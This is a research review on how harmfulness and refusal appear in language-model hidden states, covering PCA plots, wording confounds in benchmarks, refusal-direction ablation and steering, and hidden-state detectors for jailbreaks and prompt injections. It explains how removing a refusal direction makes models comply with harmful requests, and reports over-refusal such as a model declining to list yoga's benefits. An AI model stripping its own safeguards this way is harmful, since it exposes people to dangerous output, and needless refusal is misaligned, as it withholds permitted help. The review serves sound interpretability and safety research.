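The behavioural results do not show that a model with a more concentrated representation behaves more safely. Abbas and colleagues measured refusals only while interfering with the hidden states. The LAT model refused somewhat more often than the original model in one of these tests and slightly less often, within the margin of error, in another. They do not report how often the models refuse harmful or harmless requests without interference, so the rise from 54% to 74% has no measured benefit in normal use.

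Liu and colleagues measured ordinary behaviour, but their evidence conflicts. They associate concentrated variance with false refusals, yet the loss printed in their paper rewards concentration, and the models trained with it behaved better. Measuring explained variance in the same layers before and after VCL, along with correct and false refusals, would show whether concentration accompanies better or worse behaviour.

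*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that greater concentration of hidden states along one direction accompanied safer behaviour. After safety training, the largest singular value made up about 62% of the total for unsafe inputs and 12% for safe inputs, and stronger training methods separated the two groups further. Much of this work used small models trained on artificial data, in which the correct response to every unsafe input was the same special token. Uniform replies, including stock refusals in chat models, could by themselves make the hidden states more uniform, whether the refused requests are harmful or harmless.

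Hossain and colleagues argue that safety is fragile when it is concentrated in a few directions, because further training can disrupt a few directions more easily than many. Their main example is Granite Guardian, another safety classifier, whose refusals fell from 85% to 0% after harmless fine-tuning. About 77% of the change in its hidden states lay in a subspace chosen to capture safety, but this figure doesn't measure how concentrated the original representation was. The distance between the groups also fell to exactly 0.00, and the model produced no recognisable refusals or harmful answers, so fine-tuning may simply have broken it.

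## Requests matched for wording

Abbas and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, as many other studies do. Different people wrote the two collections for different purposes, and hidden states encode grammar and style as well as meaning. A direction that separates the two groups may therefore reflect differences in phrasing instead of harm.

### AdvBench commands and Alpaca instructions

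AdvBench consists of short commands, many of which open with the same few verbs, such as "write" and "develop". Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for training models to be helpful, mixes commands with questions, so the two differ in grammatical mood. Alpaca also has much longer entries that include a passage of text to work on, unless the researcher leaves those entries out. The topics barely overlap, so the vocabulary differs too. AdvBench deals with crime, weapons and hate, while Alpaca covers matters like tips for staying healthy.

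If harm and wording always change together, a plot can't show which of them separates the groups. Suppose harm shifts the average hidden state by 3 units, wording shifts it by 6, and the two shifts are at right angles. The squared distance between the group means is then 9 + 36 = 45, and wording accounts for 80% of it. If each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the means are 6.7 standard deviations apart and the groups separate cleanly on PC1. The plot would look the same if harm had caused the whole shift.

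Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how far word counts alone can separate such data. They paired harmful collections with harmless ones and trained a naive Bayes classifier on each pair. This classifier considers only how typical each word or short word sequence is of either class. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs. Probes on the final-layer state at the last token exceeded 98%, so for most pairs they improved little on the classifier.

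A few words can account for much of a classifier's performance. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 on ordinary test texts, but this fell to 0.751 on texts without the most distinctive words and to 0.706 on texts with a balanced vocabulary. The test without distinctive words was impossible for adversarial prompts, because every positive example contained at least one of the 50 strongest cue words.

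Wang and colleagues also had gpt-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In PCA plots of three models, these cleaned prompts lay among the harmful originals, and probes trained on the original data classified most of them as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that structure influences the hidden states more than meaning does.

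That conclusion is too strong for a plot of this kind, because differences in style between collections can account for both plotted components while a real difference in harm appears only on a later one. Some of the cleaned prompts may also be odd, since the instructions to gpt-4o asked for similar-sounding replacements and gave "lauder clothes" as an example for "launder money". However, the evidence that the models do understand harm is weaker than it looks. When asked directly, they classified requests as safe or unsafe with at least 96.5% accuracy, but the reported figures are for the original collections, where word cues would have been enough.

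### Commands and statements

A 2026 forum post describes an informal experiment that directly compared grammar with content. The author took 15 pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair, and used PC1 of the differences as a refusal axis. The experiment covered nine models, from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B.

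The author then placed 20 sets of four sentences on this axis. One set contains a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, a general statement about bombs, and a similar statement about candles. Such sets cross two factors, register (command or statement) and content (harmful or neutral), so that every combination occurs equally often. An analysis of variance can then estimate the two effects separately. The post reports their size as partial η²,

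partial η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error),

where SS_effect is the variation due to one factor, measured as a sum of squares, and SS_error is the variation that neither factor nor their combination explains. A value of 0 means that the factor has no effect, and a value near 1 means that its effect is much larger than the unexplained variation.

| Axis | Register | Content |
|---|---|---|
| From refusal and compliance phrases | 0.638 | 0.083 |
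| From harmful and neutral commands | 0.613 | 0.006 |

On the first axis, register had a significant effect in all nine models and content in five. Register accounted for about 1.76 times as much variation as the error term and content for about 0.09 times as much, a ratio of nearly 20 (approximate, because these are averages over models). The post describes the effect of register as eight times as large, but that figure compares partial η² values, which aren't proportional to the variation each factor causes.

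Content had almost no effect on the second axis, which is more surprising because the author built that axis from the differences between harmful and neutral commands. Subtracting the mean may explain this, since it would remove whatever all the pairs share, as it could in the paired differences of Abbas and colleagues. PC1 would then describe how the bomb–candle difference departs from the ransomware–screensaver difference, rather than what the two have in common. The author doesn't say whether the calculation subtracted the mean. If it did, the first axis has the same problem.

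The experiment averaged the hidden states of all tokens at a layer halfway through each model, which also gives register more weight than a single harmful word. Replacing "bomb" with "candle" changes one word in the average, whereas turning a command into a statement changes most of them. Turning a command into a statement also removes the request, so the comparison can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of making a request.

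The post has one author and seems to have no peer-reviewed version or independent replication. Moderators at one forum rejected it, partly because of its quality. Because the models are small and the axis comes from reply phrases instead of requests, the experiment doesn't show that plots of final-layer states at the last token have the same fault. Its crossed sentences are still a good idea, and larger studies have since used similar designs.

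### Grammar and alarming words before the reply

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ran the closest research test of grammatical form. They took 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on related topics, and had a model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms without changing its meaning. They trained a classifier on the commands alone. It works much like the cluster score of Zhao and colleagues, but uses hidden states averaged over tokens. It classified about 70% of new prompts correctly, both for commands and for each of the other forms.

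Harm can therefore be partly detected across changes in grammar. An accuracy of 70% is modest when chance is 50%, and it is far below the near-perfect accuracy on collections whose harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording. Some of the gap probably comes from matching the prompts more closely, though the methods also differ.

Refusal depended much more on grammar. All 16 models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to a larger share of harmful requests when the requests weren't phrased as commands. The grammatical form with the largest effect on each model raised that share by 15 to 71 percentage points. Klerings and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into a large number of more specific directions. When they amplified a direction associated with commands, the model refused all the harmful requests it had previously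 answered in other forms, but only 49% to 66% of the related harmless requests it had answered. Amplifying random directions turned about 18% of the answers to harmful requests into refusals.

They attribute this to training data because they found that most user prompts in three public training collections end with a command. When they trained a model on safety examples in varied grammar, compliance with harmful requests in the worst grammatical form fell from 85% to 8%. But compliance with harmful commands rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because the new mix had fewer commands among its safety examples.

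If an axis in a plot of the last token varies with grammar, that is a fault when the axis is supposed to represent harm, but it may be accurate when the axis is supposed to represent whether the model will refuse, since that decision also depends on grammar.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied vocabulary in a similar way. They appended each of 24 alarming words to each of 96 prompts, and compared the result with the same prompt plus a neutral word of equal length ("bomb" or "garden", for instance). They measured hidden states in a late layer, at the last two tokens before the reply. Subtracting the neutral version removes both the prompt and the effect of adding any word at all. Because every word occurs with every prompt, the difference *D* for prompt *p* and word *w* splits exactly into four parts:

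*D*_pw = *μ* + *A*_p + *B*_w + *I*_pw.

Here *μ* is common to all combinations, *A*_p depends on the prompt, *B*_w on the word, and *I*_pw on the combination of prompt and word. The common part made up 30% of the total squared length and the word-specific part 15%, so different alarming words push the hidden state in largely the same direction. The shift along *μ* was positive in 95% of cases on prompts and words that Zhang and colleagues had left out when estimating *μ*.

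The direction responds to words unrelated to the request. Adding such a word to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points. The models may still have been reacting to harm, by taking the altered prompt for a more harmful request. When the researchers added the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts, the models treated the word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals.

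These results also suggest why the forum experiment found so little effect of content. At the alarming word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word. The common part became larger than the word-specific part only near the reply, from layer 12 onwards. An average over all tokens at a middle layer would mostly miss the common part.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Another way to test for a wording effect is to put alarming words in both classes. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe contrasts. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe contrast is about killing a person. *XSTest* (2023), which introduced the set, attributes false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

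OR-Bench is larger and includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation as safe, plus a separate set of 655 toxic prompts. Researchers can use the toxic set in place of AdvBench, since *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that models rank almost identically by refusal rate on the two, with a correlation of 0.991.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used both sets to measure how much information hidden states add to a prompt's text. He trained probes on XSTest in four base models, which have had no chat training, and compared them with classifiers that saw only words, character sequences or the prompt's length. Each test used a type of prompt left out of training, together with its contrast, so that neither the probes nor the text classifiers could rely on alarming words they had already learned. The probes'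 AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text classifier.

This is good evidence that hidden states carry information about harm beyond simple features of the text. The probes are also unlikely to be detecting an upcoming refusal, because the models are base models. The advantage was less consistent on a second set that combined OR-Bench with 500 Alpaca instructions, where it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts as unsafe. Some of those prompts may be borderline, but Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm.

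The verb-matched questions of Zheng and colleagues also separated in final-layer plots, which supports the same conclusion. XSTest controls vocabulary better, though, because it uses the same alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts. However, Tsatsos used the full hidden state, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, so his results don't show that the difference in harm would appear in the first two principal components at the final layer.

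### A crossed design for a plot

A researcher can check a plot by writing requests in sets of four: a harmful command, a harmful question, and a harmless version of each that keeps as many words as possible. All four should ask for something, have similar lengths and end with the same token. The table shows average positions on three hypothetical axes.

| | Axis A | Axis B | Axis C |
|---|---|---|---|
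| Harmful command | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmful question | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Harmless command | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless question | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Effect of harm | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of form | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The effect of harm is the average of the two harmful rows minus the average of the two harmless ones, and the effect of form is the average for commands minus the average for questions. The interaction is the harmful–harmless gap among commands minus the same gap among questions. Axis A follows harm and axis B follows form. Axis C responds only to harmful commands, which is an extreme version of the pattern Klerings and colleagues found for refusal. If the data contained only harmful commands and harmless questions, the gap between the two groups would be 4 on every axis, so the data could not distinguish the axes.

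With equal numbers in the four groups and no interaction, the covariance matrix is

*C* = *W* + ¼*δ*ₕ*δ*ₕᵀ + ¼*δ*_w*δ*_wᵀ.

For the lengths of 3 and 6 used earlier, the variance is 1 + 9/4 = 3.25 along the harm direction and 1 + 36/4 = 10 along the wording direction. PC1 now lies along the wording direction, and harmful and harmless requests overlap on it completely. Subtracting the average of all commands from each command, and the average of all questions from each question, removes the wording term and makes the harm direction PC1.

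The researcher next fits the axes on requests that use some of the verbs, topics and sentence forms, then projects held-out requests that use the others. The four members of a set share words, so they should stay on the same side of this split, and a significance test should count sets rather than single prompts. A word-count classifier trained and tested on the same split shows how well word counts alone predict the label.

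The researcher can recolour the plot by length, topic, opening verb and source collection, and calculate how much variation each label explains along each axis. If source collection explains as much of the variation along PC1 as harmfulness does, the data can't support a claim that PC1 reflects harmfulness.

XSTest's safe prompts are useful additions to such a plot. A safe prompt may land among the harmful requests because of its alarming words or because the model is about to refuse it. The second explanation is possible because, in the study by Zhao and colleagues, refused XSTest prompts lay with refused harmful requests at the last token. Colouring the safe prompts by whether the model answered or refused them helps to separate the two explanations. If safe prompts that the model answers still lie among the harmful requests, a coming refusal can't be the reason.

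## One refusal direction or several

Two clearly separated clusters in a plot can suggest that refusal is a single linear feature, one direction along which a model moves from answering to refusing. The good evidence for this idea comes from experiments that alter the hidden states while the model runs, rather than from plots. Researchers have since argued in several studies that refusal involves more than one direction. Part of the disagreement is about whether "single" means that one direction is enough to control refusal, that no other direction can control it, or that all refusals have the same cause inside the model.

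### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every post-instruction token. They then tested these candidates on other instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model little in other ways. Removing a direction *r* of length 1 from a hidden state *h* means computing

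*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*,

which sets the component along *r* to zero and leaves the rest alone. When the researchers did this at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

These interventions show that the direction affects behaviour, which a plot cannot show. But the search looked for only one good direction, so others might also work. Removing the direction was also much less effective in Llama-2 70B when the model had its default system prompt. It then complied with only 4.4% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 62.9% when it had no system prompt. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference. Some refusals in Llama-2 may therefore depend on something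 that the direction does not capture.

### Two mechanisms in one cluster

The difference in means between refused and answered requests is always a single vector, even if several mechanisms in the model produce refusals. PCA can return many directions, but they are always at right angles to one another, and the directions those mechanisms use may not be.

Suppose that a model answers half of the requests in a data set and refuses the rest for two different reasons, A and B, equally often. The hidden states vary along three axes:

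| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of answered requests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of type A refusals | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean of type B refusals | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Variance within each group | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total variance | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Component | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |

The plot of PC1 and PC2 shows 82% of the variance, but the two types of refusal overlap exactly in it. They are 4 standard deviations apart on the third axis. The shifts for the two types are (6, 0, 2) and (6, 0, −2). The difference in means between refused and answered requests is the average of these shifts, (6, 0, 0), and matches neither. The two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they can't both be principal components, which are orthogonal.

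The effect of removing the first axis depends on the later blocks. If those blocks respond to the first coordinate, every refusal disappears, and one direction controls both kinds of refusal. If one part of the model responds to high values on the third axis and another part to low values, both kinds remain. The plot is the same in either case. A researcher could also mistake a difference in topic for a difference in how the model refuses, because requests about two topics can form two clusters even if the model refuses both in the same way.

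### t-SNE and UMAP

*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal is nonlinear and differs between model families. It compares PCA with two nonlinear methods for plotting high-dimensional data, t-SNE and UMAP.

t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points in a plane so that the probabilities there match as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Both methods adjust their scale to the local density, so a tight group and a loose one may come out the same size, and the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to the original distance. The researcher also chooses roughly how many neighbours count. If that number is small, chance gaps in an even cloud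 can become visible sub-clusters, which may change or vanish with another setting or random start.

Hildebrandt and colleagues used AdvBench and Alpaca instructions and six models from three families, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. They measured the last token after the attention module and after the MLP at each layer. Their numerical evidence is the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV). It first scales every coordinate to a standard deviation of ½, then computes

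GDV = (mean distance within groups − mean distance between groups) / √*D*,

where *D* is the number of dimensions. Completely overlapping groups score 0, and −1 indicates very strong separation. The table gives the best score for each method, with its layer in brackets.

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.45 (12 of 16) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 (24 of 28) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
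| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.46 (1 of 24) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 (4 of 28) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom-560M | −0.41 (5 of 24) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom-3B | −0.40 (6 of 30) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

Hildebrandt and colleagues interpret the better scores of t-SNE and UMAP as evidence of nonlinearity. But the scores appear to be computed on the reduced data, presumably in two dimensions, rather than on the full hidden states, which would put PCA at a disadvantage. If PC1 separates two equal groups perfectly into two tight clumps and PC2 contains only unrelated, normally distributed variation, the mean distance after scaling is about 0.56 within groups and 1.20 between them. The GDV is then (0.56 − 1.20)/√2, or −0.45, which is about what PCA scores in the table, even though the linear separation is perfect.

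The score also depends on the plot's orientation. Two small, round clusters score about −0.45 when they lie side by side, but nearly −1 when one lies diagonally above the other, because both coordinates then separate them. PCA can't produce the diagonal arrangement because its components are uncorrelated. t-SNE and UMAP can, although the orientation of their plots has no meaning.

A fairer test of nonlinearity would be to train a linear probe and a nonlinear probe on the full hidden states and compare them on new prompts. The paper reports no such probes and no interventions. In other studies, linear probes separate similar prompt collections almost perfectly, so a nonlinear probe could do only slightly better.

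The claim about model families relies largely on the PCA scores, which peak early in Qwen2, in early to middle layers in Bloom and late in Llama. The other methods put the families in a different order. In Bloom-3B, the best layer is 6 with PCA but 28 with t-SNE and 25 with UMAP. In Qwen2-0.5B, PCA separates the groups best after the first attention module, where the separation more likely reflects differences in wording than a decision to refuse. The paper also finds sub-clusters of harmful instructions in Qwen2-1.5B and suggests that they reflect more specific kinds of harm. They may, but topic or the plotting method could also produce them.

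### Cones of refusal directions

Stronger evidence for several directions comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradient descent to search directly for directions that control refusal when added or removed but have little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Each region is a cone, made up of all combinations

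λ₁*b*₁ + … + λ_N*b*_N with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the *b*ᵢ are directions at right angles to one another. The weights can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction should make refusal less likely.

The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. Still, the result shows that more than one direction can control refusal.

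A model with several refusal directions doesn't necessarily have several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of three coordinates exceeds 1, and a harmful request has the hidden state (2, 2, −2), with a sum of 2. Removing either the first or the second coordinate brings the sum to 0, so the model no longer refuses. Adding to either one raises the sum, which pushes the model toward refusal. Every direction between those two axes has the same effects, since removing it brings the sum below 0 and adding it raises the sum. The refusal directions therefore form a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal depends only on a single score.

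Wollschläger and colleagues note that directions at right angles need not be independent. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore define two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that meet this stricter condition, although each new one tended to control refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together reduced refusals further, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction.

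The paper concludes that refusal has several independent mechanisms, but the single-score model could produce much the same pattern. Its first two coordinates could vary independently and still contribute to the same sum, and removing both would lower the sum further than removing one. The experiments are therefore better evidence for several inputs to refusal than for several decisions. All the directions were also optimised for the same target replies, which the paper acknowledges may limit how distinct they are.

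Pan and colleagues studied how safety training changes hidden states in a Llama model and found one dominant direction of change and several smaller ones. At each layer, they counted the components needed to explain a chosen share of the change. With ordinary supervised training, one component was enough in the first ten layers, but the number peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the final layer. With direct preference optimisation, the number kept rising through to the final layer. A final-layer plot may therefore look simpler than a middle-layer plot of the same model, depending on the training method.

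Principal component analysis forces its components to be at right angles, so the number of components need not match the number of refusal mechanisms. Interventions provide better evidence. Removing one of the smaller components at layer 14 weakened the model's learned refusals of one kind of adversarial prompt but not of others. Removing the dominant component at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned during safety training. This suggests that several specialised signals contribute to a more general one.

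### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse harmless requests, for example because they lack the necessary information. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has a request that the model can't answer, such as one about a fictional person, a similar one that it shouldn't answer, such as one for a real person's private details, and an answerable version of each. For both types of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in last-token activations between the refused prompts and their answerable versions.

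The two resulting directions had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, close to the 0.8 in the example of two overlapping clusters. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between them. This projection equals √((1 + *c*)/2), where *c* is the cosine similarity, so it adds no new evidence. Even two directions at right angles would each have a projection of 0.71.

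Their probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals and their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, but the one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. The two types share information that a classifier can use, but they aren't interchangeable. Differences specific to each type became more prominent in the upper layers, so a final-layer plot might separate the two types where a middle-layer plot would not.

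In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refused requests, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a human being. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the directions were computed by subtracting the average state for the same set of benign prompts, which by itself makes them more alike. If the average states for two refused categories and the benign prompts lay at equal distances from a common centre, in three mutually perpendicular directions, subtracting the benign average from both categories would give two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

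Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had a similar effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Steering this strong could hide differences between the directions, but the paper reports that both rates also rose together at lower strengths. The wording of the replies varied, however. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led to replies about not being human, while the one for incomplete questions led to brief expressions of confusion.

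Removing directions revealed larger differences. Without the safety direction, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. On a mixed set of requests, removing that direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, whereas removing one direction built from all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%. The 2% to 14% range is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that refusals of harmful requests collapse without the safety direction. The 70% to 87% range suggests that refusals in different categories have much in common. Joad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a sparse autoencoder, with which they found a core of features common to all categories and others specific to a few.

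*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count directions. It defines a behaviour as *t*-dimensional if control improves with more directions, up to *t*, and then levels off, both when directions are added to induce the behaviour and when they are removed to suppress it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and different methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well. These findings agree with both Arditi's result and the cones.

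For refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. But these directions came from the ends of written replies, whereas the safety directions came from the ends of prompts, so the two cases differ in more than the reason for refusing. Hidden states at the end of a reply may reflect how a refusal is worded more than how the model decides to refuse. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing three or more directions began to make replies incoherent, so the experiment can't show how many would have been enough.

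False refusals may be more varied than refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the hidden states for false refusals need substantially more principal components to reach 80% explained variance. But more varied requests would also increase the number of components needed, even if the model refused them all for the same reason.

### Evidence for separate mechanisms

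The clearest evidence for two refusal mechanisms would be that removing one direction stops refusals of type A but leaves type B intact, while removing another does the reverse. The replies should stay coherent, and removing random directions that change the hidden states by the same amount should not have these effects. The requests should be matched for wording and harmfulness, because a topic-specific direction could otherwise be mistaken for a separate refusal mechanism. Pan and colleagues found one such selective effect, and the refusals that remained in Joad and colleagues' experiment also suggest separate mechanisms.

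If there is only one mechanism, a direction estimated from either type should affect both types similarly, and removing further directions should add little. Researchers need to test the first prediction at moderate strengths, because any two directions look alike when the model refuses everything.

A researcher who has only a plot can start by colouring the refused requests by reason for refusal and training a probe on the full hidden states to predict that reason. If the probe works on topics absent from its training data, the single cluster contains at least two kinds of request that the model represents differently. The interventions can then test whether the model also refuses them through different mechanisms.

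## From plot to detector

If unsafe requests form a separate cluster, software could flag a new request by checking where its hidden state falls. The check would add little computation, because the model computes that state anyway before it starts to reply. Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harmfulness score, works this way. But a detector has to meet a stricter standard than a plot. It must classify every request, including kinds missing from the data used to build it, and it must flag very few harmless ones.

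### Three detectors

Saglam and colleagues built a detector without PCA. They fed all 4,096 values of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct's final-layer state at the last token into a six-layer neural network. The network has 13.9 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. It sorts prompts into four classes, by whether they are harmful or benign and whether they are direct or adversarially framed (as part of a story, for instance). The training data came from WildJailbreak, a collection of about 260,000 mostly machine-written prompts.

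| Test prompts | Number | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, benign | 1,000 | 0% |
| Direct, harmful | 1,000 | 100% |
| Adversarially framed, benign | 210 | 26% |
| Adversarially framed, harmful | 2,000 | 92% |

The network chose the right one of four classes for 94.06% of the prompts (the paper's introduction gives 96.7%, which doesn't match its results table). Overall, it flagged 94.6% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. The perfect score on direct prompts is more impressive than it would be on ordinary instructions, because the direct benign prompts deliberately contain alarming words. However, the training and test prompts come from the same collection and may share a style. The researchers also tested the network on 400 harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench, but without harmless requests this test can't measure false alarms on unfamiliar data.

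In the second detector, PCA is an optional way of compressing the hidden states. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, look for adversarial prompts and for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text or images to override those of an application. They store the last-token states of about 65,000 training inputs at every layer. For a new input *x*, the detector finds the *k* most similar stored states at each layer and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers *L*:

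score(*x*) = (1/|*L*|) Σₗ (malicious neighbours at layer *l*) / *k*.

With *k* = 5 and three layers, a prompt with 5, 4 and 2 malicious neighbours scores 11/15, or 0.73. The detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

Azov and colleagues tried 64, 128, 256 and 512 components as well as the full states, and used validation data to choose among them. For text, the best settings were 64 components in Gemma-3, 512 in Phi-3.5 and 128 in SmolVLM2. For images, the full states worked best in all three models, but in Gemma-3, 64 components did almost as well and cut the search from about a second to under 50 milliseconds.

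The test set had about 1,000 harmless and 1,550 malicious inputs, mostly from collections not in the training data. The table gives F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts detected attacks, FP false alarms and FN missed attacks.

| Model | F1, text | F1, images | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 11% |
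| SmolVLM2 (2.2B) | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0% |

Some complete failures are not visible in the averages. With Gemma-3, the detector missed all 140 examples of one kind of image attack, while with Phi-3.5 it missed none. It would have been hard to predict these results from the paper's two-dimensional PCA plots, which most clearly separate text from images and show considerable overlap between malicious and harmless text. Azov and colleagues warn against reading the plots as evidence that the classes are linearly separable.

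PCA has a different purpose in a baseline from a study of household robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, distinguish instructions that sound dangerous, such as "ignite the curtain", from those that sound harmless but are physically dangerous, such as microwaving an egg. The baseline combines hidden states from several layers, reduces them with PCA (to 200 dimensions in the run with Qwen2.5-3B) and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the centre *μ* of each class:

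*D*(*x*)² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix. This distance measures each gap relative to the spread in its direction. A gap of 4 counts as 4 where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 where the standard deviation is 4.

Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix *Σ*. The hidden states of a few hundred prompts have no variance in most directions of a space with several thousand dimensions, so *Σ* has no inverse. PCA solves this by discarding those directions. *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors hidden states while the model writes its reply, also computes Mahalanobis distances in a PCA space. But PCA also drops low-variance directions, where even a small gap could add a lot to the distance, and keeps high-variance ones, where the same gap adds less.

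The baseline was trained on safe tasks and dangerous-sounding ones. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, it detected 88% to 93% of dangerous-sounding tasks but only 10% to 19% of physically dangerous ones. PCA is probably not the main cause, because a probe trained on the same tasks without PCA detected only 20% to 33% of the physical dangers. Both methods had false alarm rates below 1%, so a lower threshold would have detected more. The study's own probe, trained on both kinds of danger, detected 79% to 82% of the physical ones but flagged 12% to 14% of safe tasks. A classifier that used only the words detected 70%, with a 20% false alarm rate.

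### Variance and separation

A detector can also use a single direction and flag a request whose hidden state lies far enough along it. PC1 is one candidate, but PCA looks for the direction *v* with the largest total variance, *v*ᵀ*Cv*. For telling two groups apart, the quantity to maximise is the squared gap between their means relative to the scatter within them,

(*v* · δ)² / (*v*ᵀ*Wv*),

where δ is again the difference in means and *W* the within-group covariance. The solution is the direction *W*⁻¹δ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. A logistic probe comes close to it when both groups have bell-shaped scatter of the same form and there is enough data.

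Suppose two groups of equal size have means that differ by 2 on each of two axes, and the variance within the groups is 1 on the first axis and 16 on the second. The table shows how well each direction would classify new points, with a threshold halfway between the means.

| Direction | Gap between means, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.53 | 60.5% |
| Difference in means | 0.97 | 68.6% |
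| Fisher's discriminant | 2.06 | 84.9% |

PC1 lies almost along the second axis because the points vary most there. The difference in means gives both axes equal weight, while the discriminant relies mainly on the first, where little scatter obscures the gap. But the discriminant requires a good estimate of *W*, which takes many examples when the hidden states have thousands of dimensions. The difference in means doesn't use *W*, so it can do better when examples are few.

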